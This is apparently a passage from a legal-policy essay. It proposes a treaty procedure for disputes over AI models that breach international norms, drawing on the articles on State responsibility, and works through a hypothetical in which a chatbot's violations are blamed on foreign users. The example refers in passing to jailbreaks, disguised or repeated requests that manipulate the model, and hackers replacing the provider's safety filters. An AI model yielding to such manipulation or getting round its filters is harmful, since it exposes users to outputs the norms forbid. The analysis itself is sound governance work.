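The articles in *State responsibility* set up no court or inspectorate. The Commission considered rules for settling disputes and left them out, so an AI treaty needs its own. One possible procedure, with illustrative deadlines, is:

| Step | What happens | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The accuser hands over its requests, replies, settings and number of attempts | Records frozen the same day |
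| Joint retest | Both sides draw a fresh sample under the agreed method | 30 days |
| Repair | The home state orders a correction, and inspectors test again | 14 days for a known bypass, 60 days for retraining |
| Finding | Experts rule on the rate, then a council of states rules on the home state's diligence | 60 days |
| Response | Measures grow with the gravity of the breach and end when the state complies | Review every quarter |

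The accuser and the accused should have no vote in the council. Separating the council's ruling from the experts' also makes political pressure easier to see, because the council can excuse a state but can't change the measured rate.

Even after a successful repair ends the excess, the council could still find that a state had earlier neglected its duty to monitor. The response should then be mild, such as a public finding and more frequent inspections.

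If the state refuses to comply, an injured state may take countermeasures, temporarily ceasing to perform some of its obligations toward the violator. *State responsibility* requires these to be proportionate and aimed at restoring compliance. The injured state normally must first demand compliance, announce the measures and offer to negotiate. Countermeasures can't involve force or violate fundamental human rights. If a model gives more careless medical advice than the norm allows, suspending a promise to share AI test data might be a proportionate response, but breaking an unrelated disarmament treaty would not.

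### A state that blames foreign users

Suppose State B collects 3,000 replies from the example service, whose home state is State A, finds 8 violations, and sends a notice. That result justifies a joint retest but shouldn't count toward the verdict, since State B may have picked the sample with the most violations. The joint retest finds 41 violations in 20,000 replies drawn from real traffic, well above 29, the highest count that could still leave the verdict undetermined.

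State A argues that users in State B provoked the violations, because they received 25 of the 41 violating replies. The count alone doesn't prove this, because if State B supplies 60% of the traffic, about 25 of any 41 violations should involve its users. The norm also has no exception for foreigners, and a provider that offers a service abroad should expect foreign requests.

State A has a better argument if the requests manipulated the model. If the experts agree that 9 of the 41 violations followed disguised or endlessly repeated requests, the remaining 32 still exceed the limit. If they exclude 15, the remaining 26 don't settle the result, and the inspectors need a larger sample. The excluded cases then count as evidence about the model's resistance to manipulation, and any bypass they reveal starts the repair deadline.

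The experts can also avoid the argument over foreign manipulation by writing ordinary requests that match the reference use and sending them through new accounts. If the rate is still about 0.2%, manipulation can't explain it.

State A might plead *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control that makes compliance materially impossible. Under Article 23 of *State responsibility*, the plea fails if the state helped to cause the situation or had accepted the risk of it. Jailbreaks are a well-known risk of offering a chatbot to the public, so the plea would almost never succeed. It would be more plausible if foreign hackers had secretly replaced the provider's filters, and State A had required reasonable security and acted as soon as it learned of the attack.

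If State B's intelligence service had organized the manipulation, State B would be responsible for it under Article 4, because the service is part of the state. Article 39 would also reduce any compensation State B could claim, since it had contributed to its own injury. But if the fresh sample showed an excess in ordinary use too, State A would still have to correct the excess.

Suppose State A does so. Its regulator had passed the service in an adequate test five weeks before the notice, and now orders a repair within 60 days. A new sample of 100,000 replies then contains 70 violations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.055% to 0.088%, which is below the limit. The provider exceeded the norm and may owe a fine at home, but the council should find no breach by State A, because it required compliance, monitored the service and corrected the failure as it had promised. If State A had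 instead been notified of the 41 violations, blamed foreigners and ordered nothing, it would have been in breach too.
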